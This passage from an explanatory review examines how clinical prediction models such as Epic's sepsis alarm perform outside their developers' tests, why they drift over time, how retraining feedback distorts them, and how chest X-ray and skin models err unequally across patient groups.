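But the pattern depends heavily on hospitals A and B. Among the other seven, sepsis rate and AUROC are barely related. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effects of cancer, other conditions and the sepsis rate. Doctors at some hospitals may simply have ordered tests and antibiotics sooner. Even so, the best AUROC in the table, 0.72, is below Epic's range.

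Patel and colleagues combined these results with the two Michigan studies, covering 922,754 hospital stays in total. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Almost all of the variation between results (99.7%) reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so 0.65 is a poor guide to how the alarm would perform at any particular hospital.

The evidence is also narrower than the number of stays suggests. Nine of the eleven results come from Lyons and colleagues. The two Michigan studies cover overlapping dates at the same hospital, so the meta-analysis probably counted many stays twice. Kamran and colleagues reported three figures, and the meta-analysis used 0.62, the one for scores before patients met the criteria. Either of the other two would have been defensible for a different question.

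The same review covered several other Epic models, some of which held up much better.

| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model predicts death on the ward or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Hospitals record the time of both events, so researchers have less room to disagree about what happened and when. That may be one reason its results in outside evaluations were so close to Epic's own.

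### The second version

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaces the weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. The researchers set each system's alarm threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

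| | Michigan | Oregon (OHSU) | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Median length of stay | 0.9 days | 1.25 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, so two of the four systems had better results than Epic's own tests. Version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. Comparing the two versions on these patients is fairer than comparing version 2's results with the 0.63 from 2021, because the 2021 test covered only admitted patients, while the new one also included people who visited the emergency department and went home.

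The new version's performance also fell less than the old one's under a strict timing rule. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. At Mass General Brigham, excluding scores after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics made little difference, but excluding those after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC under Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. A measure of precision rose at the same time, so the lactate restriction probably changed the mix of patients as well as the scores.

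The thresholds needed to catch the same share of cases varied so much that no single setting would suit every hospital. Michigan needed 14 and Emory needed 37. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many cases without knowing it, which is a reason to test the model locally first.

The sensitivity of 60% also overstates the share of sepsis cases that the alarm detected. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The alarm could not have warned anyone about those patients, so it detected only about 42% of all cases there.

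The alarm was also live during the study. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as infected if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. An alarm can prompt them to do both, which could make a false warning look correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, so a large effect is unlikely. The silent test at Mass General Brigham, which avoids this problem, gave a similar AUROC.

### Why most warnings are false even when AUROC is high

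Duke University's sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, scored higher still at Summa Health, a community health system, where researchers tested it on 205,005 encounters and found AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960. A model can therefore move from an academic hospital to community hospitals and still rank patients very well. But the result doesn't prove that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's model, because the researchers didn't run both on the same patients in that test, and the choice of patients and definition of sepsis can easily change AUROC by this much.

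Even a model with an AUROC of 0.96 would raise many false alarms. Suppose the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves of equal width. At that AUROC, a threshold that catches 80% of sepsis cases also flags about 5% of everyone else. If 2% of patients have sepsis, then among 10,000 patients the model correctly flags 160 and wrongly flags about 500, so roughly three of every four warnings are false.

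A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee fewer false warnings for each true one. The following figures scale the four-system results for MetroHealth and Oregon to 10,000 encounters each.

| | MetroHealth | Oregon (OHSU) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Patients with sepsis | 178 | 642 |
| Correct warnings | 107 | 385 |
| False warnings | about 430 | about 1,100 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 26% |

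MetroHealth's alarm ranked patients better and wrongly flagged a much smaller share of them, but a warning there was less likely to be correct because so few patients had sepsis.

High AUROCs can also come from easy comparisons. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Much of the higher figure came from ranking people well enough to go home below people who were not, a distinction doctors can usually make themselves.

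This may also explain some of the differences between the four health systems. Emory and MetroHealth had the highest AUROCs, and half of their encounters lasted about five hours or less. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that patients at these two systems were less complex and more often arrived with sepsis already developing, which is easier to predict than sepsis that begins later in the stay.

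### Counting patients or counting predictions

All the AUROCs above treat each stay or visit as one case, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a clinician may see several alarms for the same patient.

A hypothetical patient develops sepsis 60 hours after admission. The score crosses the threshold at hour 5, falls, and crosses it again at hour 55. This is one success if results are counted by patient. If they are counted by prediction, with eight hours allowed for sepsis to develop, the first warning is false and the second is correct.

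Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two methods on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They ran version 2 silently and without local tuning.

| | By patient | By prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alarms for each true one | 6 | 24 |

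Counting by patient favours the model in two ways. For patients with sepsis, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, which discards any earlier false alarm. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay, but half of these stays lasted less than five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis, so there was little time for a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues add that nobody could choose scores this way in practice, because it requires knowing in advance when sepsis will begin.

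The four-system study also measured accuracy per prediction, but its AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.85 with a 12-hour limit. Local tuning may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour after admission and then averaged the results. Most sepsis began in the first 12 hours, when scores also tended to be highest. Pooling all hours therefore raises a model's measured accuracy when it ranks new arrivals above patients who have been in hospital for days, much as a pneumonia model's measured accuracy can rise because it recognises the hospital. Comparing patients at the same hour removes this effect.

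The better method depends on what the hospital does with the warnings. If staff put a flagged patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, one early warning may be enough, so counting by patient is reasonable. If every alarm interrupts a nurse, the number of false alarms for each true one matters more. In the four-system study, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours.

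Hospitals often mute repeat alarms to reduce this burden. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute after each alarm greatly reduced the number of alarms, but most of the remaining ones were false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUROC by prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early in their stay, and the mute can then silence a later, correct alarm.

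## Why do models get worse in the same hospital over time?

A model usually stays unchanged while the hospital around it changes. Different patients arrive, staff record data in new ways and treatment improves. In most long studies, the model still ranks patients by risk about as well as before, but its risk estimates become less accurate over time, usually by becoming too high. Ranking failed most clearly after one hospital abruptly changed how it recorded data. Using a model can also distort the data for training its replacement, because doctors act on its warnings and so change what happens to patients.

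### Changed patients: the sepsis alarm in April 2020

The University of Michigan paused its Epic sepsis alarm in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, to check whether they had increased. The count used a threshold of 6 and included at most one alert per patient per day.

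| | Three weeks before the first Covid-19 case | Week of the first case | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 9,830 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 921 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 9% | 21% | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last row occurred because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which kept many of the healthier patients at home. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to 14% (953 of 6,634). But their absence would not have added any alerts, and the daily number rose by 43% in the six weeks between the first and third columns. The patients in hospital after the pandemic arrived must have triggered alerts more often than those they replaced.

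The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the count does not show whether the extra alerts were wrong. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many alerts may have identified people in real danger. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless calls the extra alerts spurious. Both accounts could be right, because an alert can correctly identify a very sick patient and still prompt the wrong response. Many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection.

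The episode is therefore good evidence that a change in the patient population can overwhelm staff with alerts, but weaker evidence that the model became less accurate.

### Changed records: a new computer system in intensive care

A model can also fail when the patients stay the same. In 2008 the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its intensive-care record system, CareVue, with MetaVision, which stored the same measurements under new codes. Heart rate, for example, moved from item 211 to item 220045, so a model trained to use item 211 would no longer receive a heart rate.

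Many researchers build models on this hospital's records, but the public version, MIMIC-III, disguises the dates of care to protect patients' privacy. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) got permission to use the real years. They tried to predict whether patients would die in intensive care, using data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 stays. For each year from 2003 to 2012, they trained four kinds of model on all earlier years and tested them on that year.

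They did this first with 181 raw codes. Then they used expert knowledge to group the codes by hand into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes counted as heart rate. The largest fall in the table is the difference between the first test year and the worst later year.

| Model | Average AUROC, raw codes | Average AUROC, grouped | Largest fall, raw codes | Largest fall, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
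| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (a neural network designed for missing data) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The patients and outcomes were the same in both versions, so most of the random forest's fall of 0.29 came from the codes. Everything else that changed at the hospital over the decade accounted for at most 0.06 of that fall. The LSTM still lost 0.13 after grouping, so grouping did not work equally well for every model.

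Adding new data each year did not quickly repair the models that used raw codes. Only the GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of records from the new system. Using software to group codes by matching their descriptions to a medical dictionary helped the logistic regression and the GRU-D somewhat, but not the other two models.

A random split would have hidden much of this. When Nestor and colleagues mixed all the years together, as most users of the public data have to, the random forest scored 0.82 with raw codes, but it averaged only 0.76 when they tested it on future years. With grouped codes, the two scores were almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.85.

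This was an extreme change at one hospital. Staff who replace a whole record system will probably expect to reconnect any model that depends on it. A smaller change is easier to miss. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* warns that even a routine software update can change a variable's definition and lead to incorrect predictions.

### Changed outcomes: kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

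Slower changes tend to affect calibration first. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict a sudden loss of kidney function during a hospital stay. They used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals nationwide to build the models and tested each one on admissions from the following nine years. All seven ranked patients by risk as well at the end as at the start, but all came to overpredict the risk.

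Van Calster and colleagues report that the AUROCs stayed at roughly 0.75 while the share of patients with kidney injury fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that still predicted 7.7% on average would have overestimated the risk by about a quarter by the end. The models' actual predictions may have been even higher, because the patients were getting older and more of them had a history of diabetes or cancer. Something outside the models must have been lowering the risk for patients with a given history. Better care is a plausible explanation, but the figures do not establish it.

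A model's calibration can get worse without any change in its AUROC. Suppose a model was perfectly calibrated when its developers built it, and better care has since halved every patient's risk. Every prediction is now double the true risk.

| Patients | Predicted risk | True risk now | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 30% | 60 | 30 |
| 300 | 20% | 10% | 60 | 30 |
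| 600 | 4% | 2% | 24 | 12 |
| All 1,000 | 14.4% | 7.2% | 144 | 72 |

Sorting the rows by predicted or true risk gives the same order, so AUROC is 0.78 either way. But if the hospital gives a risky treatment to anyone whose predicted risk is 15% or more, it will treat 400 patients, although only the 100 in the top row still have a true risk that high. The treatment made sense for the other 300 when their risk was 20%, but it doesn't at 10%. Staff wouldn't notice a change in the number of alarms, because the model still flags the same 400 patients.

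In the veterans' hospitals, overprediction grew over the years in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, repeated the comparison for deaths within 30 days of admission. There, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest, so regression does not always get much worse over time.

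In both sets of models, overprediction grew as the outcome became rarer. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such drift affects only the overall level of risk or also the weight a model should give each fact about a patient. The study analysed 25,344 admissions to 34 Polish intensive care units between 2010 and 2020. The registry kept the same definitions throughout, which avoids the problem that Nestor and colleagues found.

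The researchers divided the admissions into five consecutive periods, fitted a model to the earlier ones and tested it on the next. They then compared its predictions with what happened, using the equation

log-odds of death = a + b × log-odds predicted by the model

A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. If only a changes, every patient's odds are wrong by the same factor, but their ranking stays the same. If b moves away from 1, the model's weights no longer fit. Liberski and colleagues found the first pattern in their last period, from late 2016 to January 2020, when the model still ranked patients well but overpredicted deaths.

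The link between death and 22 of the 48 patient characteristics changed significantly over the decade, but most of those changes reflected shifts in the mix of patients and in which units contributed data. Only six changes remained significant after the researchers adjusted for both.

The overprediction is a little uncertain because 756 admissions in the last period, about 15% of the total, have an outcome code whose meaning the researchers could not confirm. They counted these patients as survivors. Other fields in the records support that choice, but if any of these patients died, the model overpredicted deaths by less than it appears.

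### When a model's success makes it look wrong

Davis and colleagues tested their models on past records, so no doctor was acting on the predictions. Once doctors do act on them, a useful model can start to look inaccurate because doctors prevent some of the outcomes it predicts.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients who each have a 40% risk of dying under ordinary care. Doctors treat all of them early and halve the risk, so 20 die instead of 40. Judged by the hospital's records, the model appears to have overestimated the risk twofold, although 40% was correct without the early treatment.

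Retraining a model on patients who were treated early because of its predictions can undo the benefit. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain condition die without early treatment, and 20 die with it. A model retrained on the treated patients learns that such patients have a 20% risk. If the hospital acts only on risks above 30%, the new model no longer triggers early treatment for them, and 40 of the next 100 die.

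Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that this feedback makes a model appear to degrade faster the better the model and the treatment it prompts are at improving outcomes. They add that refitting the model may not be the best response.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) describes a problem with refitting a model to data collected while it was in use. The refitted model estimates the risk for patients whose doctors already have the old model's advice, but doctors usually read the score as the risk without that advice. The paper argues that safe updating needs recent data on patients treated without any model. To get such data, a hospital would have to withhold the score from some patients, who might have benefited from it.

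Akhil Vaid of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues simulated the problem with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two health systems. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results for three situations:

- A hospital used a model that predicts death, then retrained it once on the resulting records. The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity.
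- A hospital used a model for acute kidney injury, then built a new model to predict death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity.
- A hospital used both models at once. Each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

*No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (Gotkine, 2023) reports the first loss at a fixed sensitivity of 90%, so the retrained model would raise more false alarms to catch the same share of deaths. The second result means that a model can get worse even if nobody has used it, because a different model has already changed the patients' outcomes.

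These losses are simulated, and their size depends on assumptions about how often doctors act on a warning and how well the treatment works. They are better evidence that the damage is possible than of how large it is in real hospitals. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, which describes the same work, stresses the need to track which patients a model's predictions have affected. Without that information, when a patient survives after a warning, developers cannot tell whether the alarm was false or helped to prevent a death.

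Feedback can also make a model raise more false alarms. A false sepsis alarm, for example, can lead doctors to record sepsis in a patient who doesn't have it, and a model retrained on those records learns to flag more such patients. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of intensive-care records in which repeated updates could raise the false-positive rate while AUROC looked stable. Retraining on the full history did less damage than updating on recent data alone, presumably because older records dilute the mistaken labels.

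### How often does performance decline?

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021) screened 4,457 publications for *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* and found only 15 studies that tried to protect clinical models against change over time. Calibration worsened in all 11 studies that measured it, while ranking worsened in only three of the 12 that measured it.

All three used data from Beth Israel Deaconess, and two were by Nestor and colleagues, who studied the 2008 change of record system. The review's evidence for a loss of ranking therefore comes from one hospital and largely from one event. Studies that set out to fix a decline are also more likely than others to involve a model that declined, so the nine without a clear loss of ranking are more reassuring.

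These findings are not conclusive, though. All nine studies used data from several hospitals, and pooling can hide a sharp fall in performance at one hospital. Thirteen of the 15 studies used logistic regression, so the review provides less evidence about newer methods. The studies also had no agreed threshold for how large a drop counts as deterioration.

Later work mostly shows the same pattern. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Its developers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017, then ran it on the next six years without retraining. It ranked the later patients slightly better, with an average AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.860 in the training period.

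The same model became much worse at forecasting how many beds the hospital would need. Adding up every patient's predicted risk gives the expected number of admissions, so small errors in the same direction accumulate. The average daily error rose from 0.04 beds in the training period to 7.42 beds in the simulation. The first figure is misleadingly low because developers fitted the model to that data, but performance was clearly worst between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic.

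A model that predicts hospital admission from children's emergency visits also lost calibration when its developers did not retrain it. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 5.2 percentage points for the unchanged model and 3.1 points for one retrained every week.

The main recent exception concerns suicide attempts. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, trained models on mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, using records that spanned both the change of diagnosis codes from ICD-9 to ICD-10 and the pandemic. They compared old models with new ones on the same year's patients and measured the loss as

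(AUROC of new model − AUROC of old model) / (AUROC of new model − 0.5)

The loss is the percentage of the new model's advantage over chance that the old model lacks. For models trained on all the data available at the time, it averaged 5.1% after two years and 12.1% after eight. If chance is 0.50 and a new model scored 0.80, an eight-year-old model would score about 0.76. Models trained on a single year's data lost more than 17% after eight years.

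Factors other than ageing may explain some of this loss. Older models of the first kind were trained on fewer years of data, so they would probably have been weaker even if nothing had changed. The researchers also identified suicide attempts from diagnosis codes, so the new coding system may have changed which patients counted as having attempted suicide. But the models declined even though the researchers had grouped related codes into clinical categories, much as Nestor and colleagues did.

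Whether a drift in calibration matters depends on what the hospital uses the model for. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at several hospitals over a period of years. AUROC was stable, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium. The shift did not make the models less useful for clinical decisions, as measured by weighing the benefit of correct warnings against the harm of false ones. Calibration errors would matter more to a manager who adds up the same kind of predictions to plan beds.

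## Which patients bear the errors when the training data leave them out?

Models can be less accurate for groups that are scarce in the training data, and an average score can hide the difference. Researchers have found gaps in accuracy by sex, age, race and skin tone in models for chest X-rays and skin disease. Such gaps may also arise because a disease is more common or looks different in one group, or because doctors have missed it more often in that group. These causes need different remedies. Models adjusted to be fair at one hospital have often been unfair at others.

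### How an average hides a group

Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients in one group and 70% in another. Its overall accuracy is 92.5% if the first group makes up 90% of the patients, and 82.5% if the groups are equal in size. Among 1,000 patients with the 90/10 split, the model makes 45 errors in the large group and 30 in the small one, so a tenth of the patients bear 40% of the errors.

Training has a similar weakness because developers usually adjust a model to reduce its average error over all cases. If one group is nine times as large as the other, one percentage point of accuracy in the large group counts as much as nine points in the small one. When improving accuracy for one group reduces it for the other, training favours the large group.

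### Sex and chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise 14 chest diseases in the NIH's X-rays. Images of women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each training set. The male and female images included equal numbers of cases of each disease, so a difference in prevalence could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

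Networks trained only on men did worse on women than networks trained on women, and the reverse was also true. When one sex supplied a quarter of the images, average AUROC for that sex was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. But a balanced set worked about as well for each sex as a set containing only that sex. Beyond a certain number, extra images of women apparently improved performance on women no more than extra images of men did. The same tendency appeared with other network designs and in CheXpert, a collection from Stanford.

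Women account for 43.5% of the NIH images and about 40% of CheXpert, so both collections are closer to balance than the experimental sets that led to worse predictions. The experiment didn't test mixtures like these, so it doesn't show that either collection puts women at a disadvantage. Women also don't always get the worse predictions, as *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* shows.

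Anatomy could also produce a gap in accuracy between women and men that balancing the training data would not remove. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) notes that breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed on an X-ray, which is known to make the image harder for doctors to read. That does not establish that it explains differences in a model's accuracy.

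### Dark skin and uncommon diseases

Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested dermatology models on a deliberately diverse set of photographs with diagnoses confirmed by pathology. According to the 2026 review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, the models did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases. Targeted fine-tuning reduced the gap, so missing training examples were probably part of the cause.

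*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that AUROC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. It attributes this to unbalanced training data, but the difference alone can't establish the cause. Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, cite a study of software that outlines skin lesions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the software's outlines and the correct ones was 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin.

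Researchers also disagree about how to measure skin tone. Many studies use the Fitzpatrick scale, which was not designed as a general scale of skin tone, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) reports doubts about its validity and repeatability. The review adds that Diverse Dermatology Images, the collection created to improve diversity, is still small compared with the large X-ray collections.

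Training data can leave patients out because of their disease as well as their skin. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 skin-image competition scored 82.0% on familiar kinds of images and 58.8% on a set meant to reflect the variety of clinical practice. These scores are balanced accuracy, which gives rare diagnoses as much weight as common ones. Diagnoses absent from training were particularly difficult. A model that has no category for a patient's disease may confidently give a wrong diagnosis when referring the patient to a doctor would be safer.

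### Who gets a false all-clear?

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined which patients a model would wrongly classify as healthy. They trained networks on three public X-ray collections, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in total. An image counted as "no finding" if its labels included none of the listed diseases. The underdiagnosis rate was the share of images with a recorded disease that the network classified as "no finding".

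In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, an American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women.

Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the combined collection, but in the NIH collection the rate was highest for men and for patients over 80. The NIH collection has few images of people that old, and the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses that it is studying. The findings on race and insurance come from MIMIC-CXR alone, which has that information only for patients admitted to intensive care, so those comparisons left out about 100,000 X-rays.

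### Could prevalence explain the gap?

*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) objected that the study could not separate a biased model from biased data. *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), also sent to the journal, discussed other possible explanations.

One such explanation is prevalence. In CheXpert, "no finding" applies to 9% of Black women over 40 and 21% of those under 40. A calibrated model that can estimate age from the image should take this into account. Suppose an X-ray looks a certain way five times as often in patients with no finding as in patients with disease. Bayes' rule multiplies each group's odds of "no finding" by five:

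- Over 40: 5 × 0.09 / 0.91 = 0.49, which is a probability of 33%.
- Under 40: 5 × 0.21 / 0.79 = 1.33, which is a probability of 57%.

With a threshold of 50%, the model clears the younger woman but flags the older one, even though their X-rays provide the same evidence. It will therefore miss disease in a larger share of ill women among the younger group than among the older group, and raise fewer false alarms about younger women who are well.

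Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis. They argued that random label errors would have increased both. That is a good argument against random errors, but a difference in disease prevalence between the groups can produce the same pattern.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also measured what share of the patients whom the networks called healthy were actually ill. This share was lower among women and young people, which reverses the apparent bias. They attribute the result to the lower prevalence of disease in these groups. Although the networks are more likely to miss disease in a young patient who is ill, a young patient they call healthy is less likely to be ill than an older one.

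The original paper had anticipated the point about prevalence and argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal anyway, because a missed diagnosis puts patients at a disadvantage whatever the reason. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the harm may be the same, but developers need to know the cause to choose a remedy.

### Could the labels explain it?

Bernhardt and colleagues argued that biased labels can make a fair model look unfair. Suppose 100 people in a group are ill, but doctors recorded the disease in only 80. A perfect model flags all 100, and the test counts 20 of them as false alarms. A model that has learned to miss the same 20 people gets a perfect score. Splitting the data randomly into training and test sets can't reveal this because both sets contain the same kind of labeling errors.

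In this example, however, the perfect model appears to overdiagnose the group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the opposite, since their networks classified patients as healthy who were recorded as ill. Missed diagnoses in the test labels can't easily explain that, but missed diagnoses in the training labels might, because they could teach the networks to classify similar patients as healthy. The researchers suspect that the networks amplified an existing bias in medical care, but they had no independent diagnoses to prove it.

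The labels also contain errors from the software that extracted them from radiologists' reports. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) cites an F1 score of 54.3% for the software's "no finding" labels in MIMIC-CXR. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and a perfect score is 100%. A radiologist checked the software's labels against a sample of reports and found no significant difference in accuracy between sexes or ethnic groups, so the software is a less likely cause of the gaps. But the radiologist saw only the reports and could not tell whether the original doctors had missed more disease in some groups.

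Having radiologists re-read the images doesn't always settle whether a label is correct. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists reviewed 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They disagreed with the labels most often for pneumonia, pneumothorax and fluid around the lungs. These conditions can be hard to see on a frontal X-ray, so some of the disagreement reflects differences between experts rather than mistakes in the labels.

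### Matching the remedy to the cause

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, argue that, as with other kinds of shift, the data alone cannot show why groups differ. The table includes the kinds of cause they describe, plus a shortage of data.

| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few patients from a group | Few photographs of a disease on dark skin | Collect more, or fine-tune on those available |
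| The disease is more common in a group | Alzheimer's disease in older people | Let the model use age |
| The disease only seems more common in a group | Unequal access to skin clinics affects who appears in the data | Rebalance the data, or prevent the model from using race |
| The disease looks different in a group | Breast cancer in men and women | Let the model use sex |
| Doctors scan a group at a different stage | Regions refer patients for ultrasound at different times | Collect better data |
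| Doctors label a group by a different standard | Doctors miss more disease in one group | Have experts label the cases again |

The wrong remedy can do harm. Forcing a brain-scan model to ignore age would discard a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. Collecting more images of a group whose disease doctors often miss would add wrong labels. When a disease really looks different in two groups, it may also be harder to detect in one, so unequal accuracy doesn't prove that the model is flawed.

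Jones and colleagues suggest imagining a clinic without the bias and asking whether the link between group and disease would still exist. Age would still predict Alzheimer's disease, but a difference caused by unequal access to a clinic would disappear. They acknowledge that this is a simplified guide and real cases require medical and ethical judgement.

Bernhardt and colleagues suggest adjusting decision thresholds when groups differ only in their mix of patients or in prevalence. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see practical problems with giving each group its own threshold. Dividing MIMIC-CXR patients by two sexes, five age bands and six racial categories would require 60 thresholds, some based on very few patients. People may also describe their race differently at different times.

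### What does it mean that a model can recognise race?

Gichoya and colleagues (2022) found that networks could identify patients' recorded race from medical images alone. According to *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, a review that describes the preprint of this work, the networks also succeeded on images from outside the training data. Differences in age or tissue density did not explain the result. The clues were spread over the whole image, and some networks still recognised race after the researchers had degraded the images so much that experts could not tell they were medical images.

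The networks learned to predict patients' self-reported race, so a disease model could use race as a shortcut, much as a pneumonia model can use the hospital. Deleting race from the patient's record won't prevent this. The finding doesn't show that any particular disease model uses race this way. It also doesn't show that race is a biological category, because the networks were predicting what patients had reported.

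### Does fairness carry over to another hospital?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether disease models rely on demographic information. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, pneumothorax or "no finding", varying the training method and settings. They then froze each network's internal features and measured how well those features predicted a patient's age, sex, race, or sex and race together.

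The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients the network missed. Networks whose features revealed more about a patient's group tended to have larger gaps. For the "no finding" label and age groups, the correlation was 0.82. This is stronger evidence of shortcuts than a network's ability to recognise race, but it does not prove that shortcuts caused the gaps, which could partly reflect the differences in prevalence that Bernhardt and colleagues described.

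Several training methods reduced the gaps in Boston. Some gave more weight to underrepresented groups. Others trained a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's features, and adjusted the first network to make that prediction less accurate. For an enlarged heart, ordinary training left a gap of 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. The best alternatives almost eliminated it with little loss of AUROC. But among networks for "no finding", those with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups.

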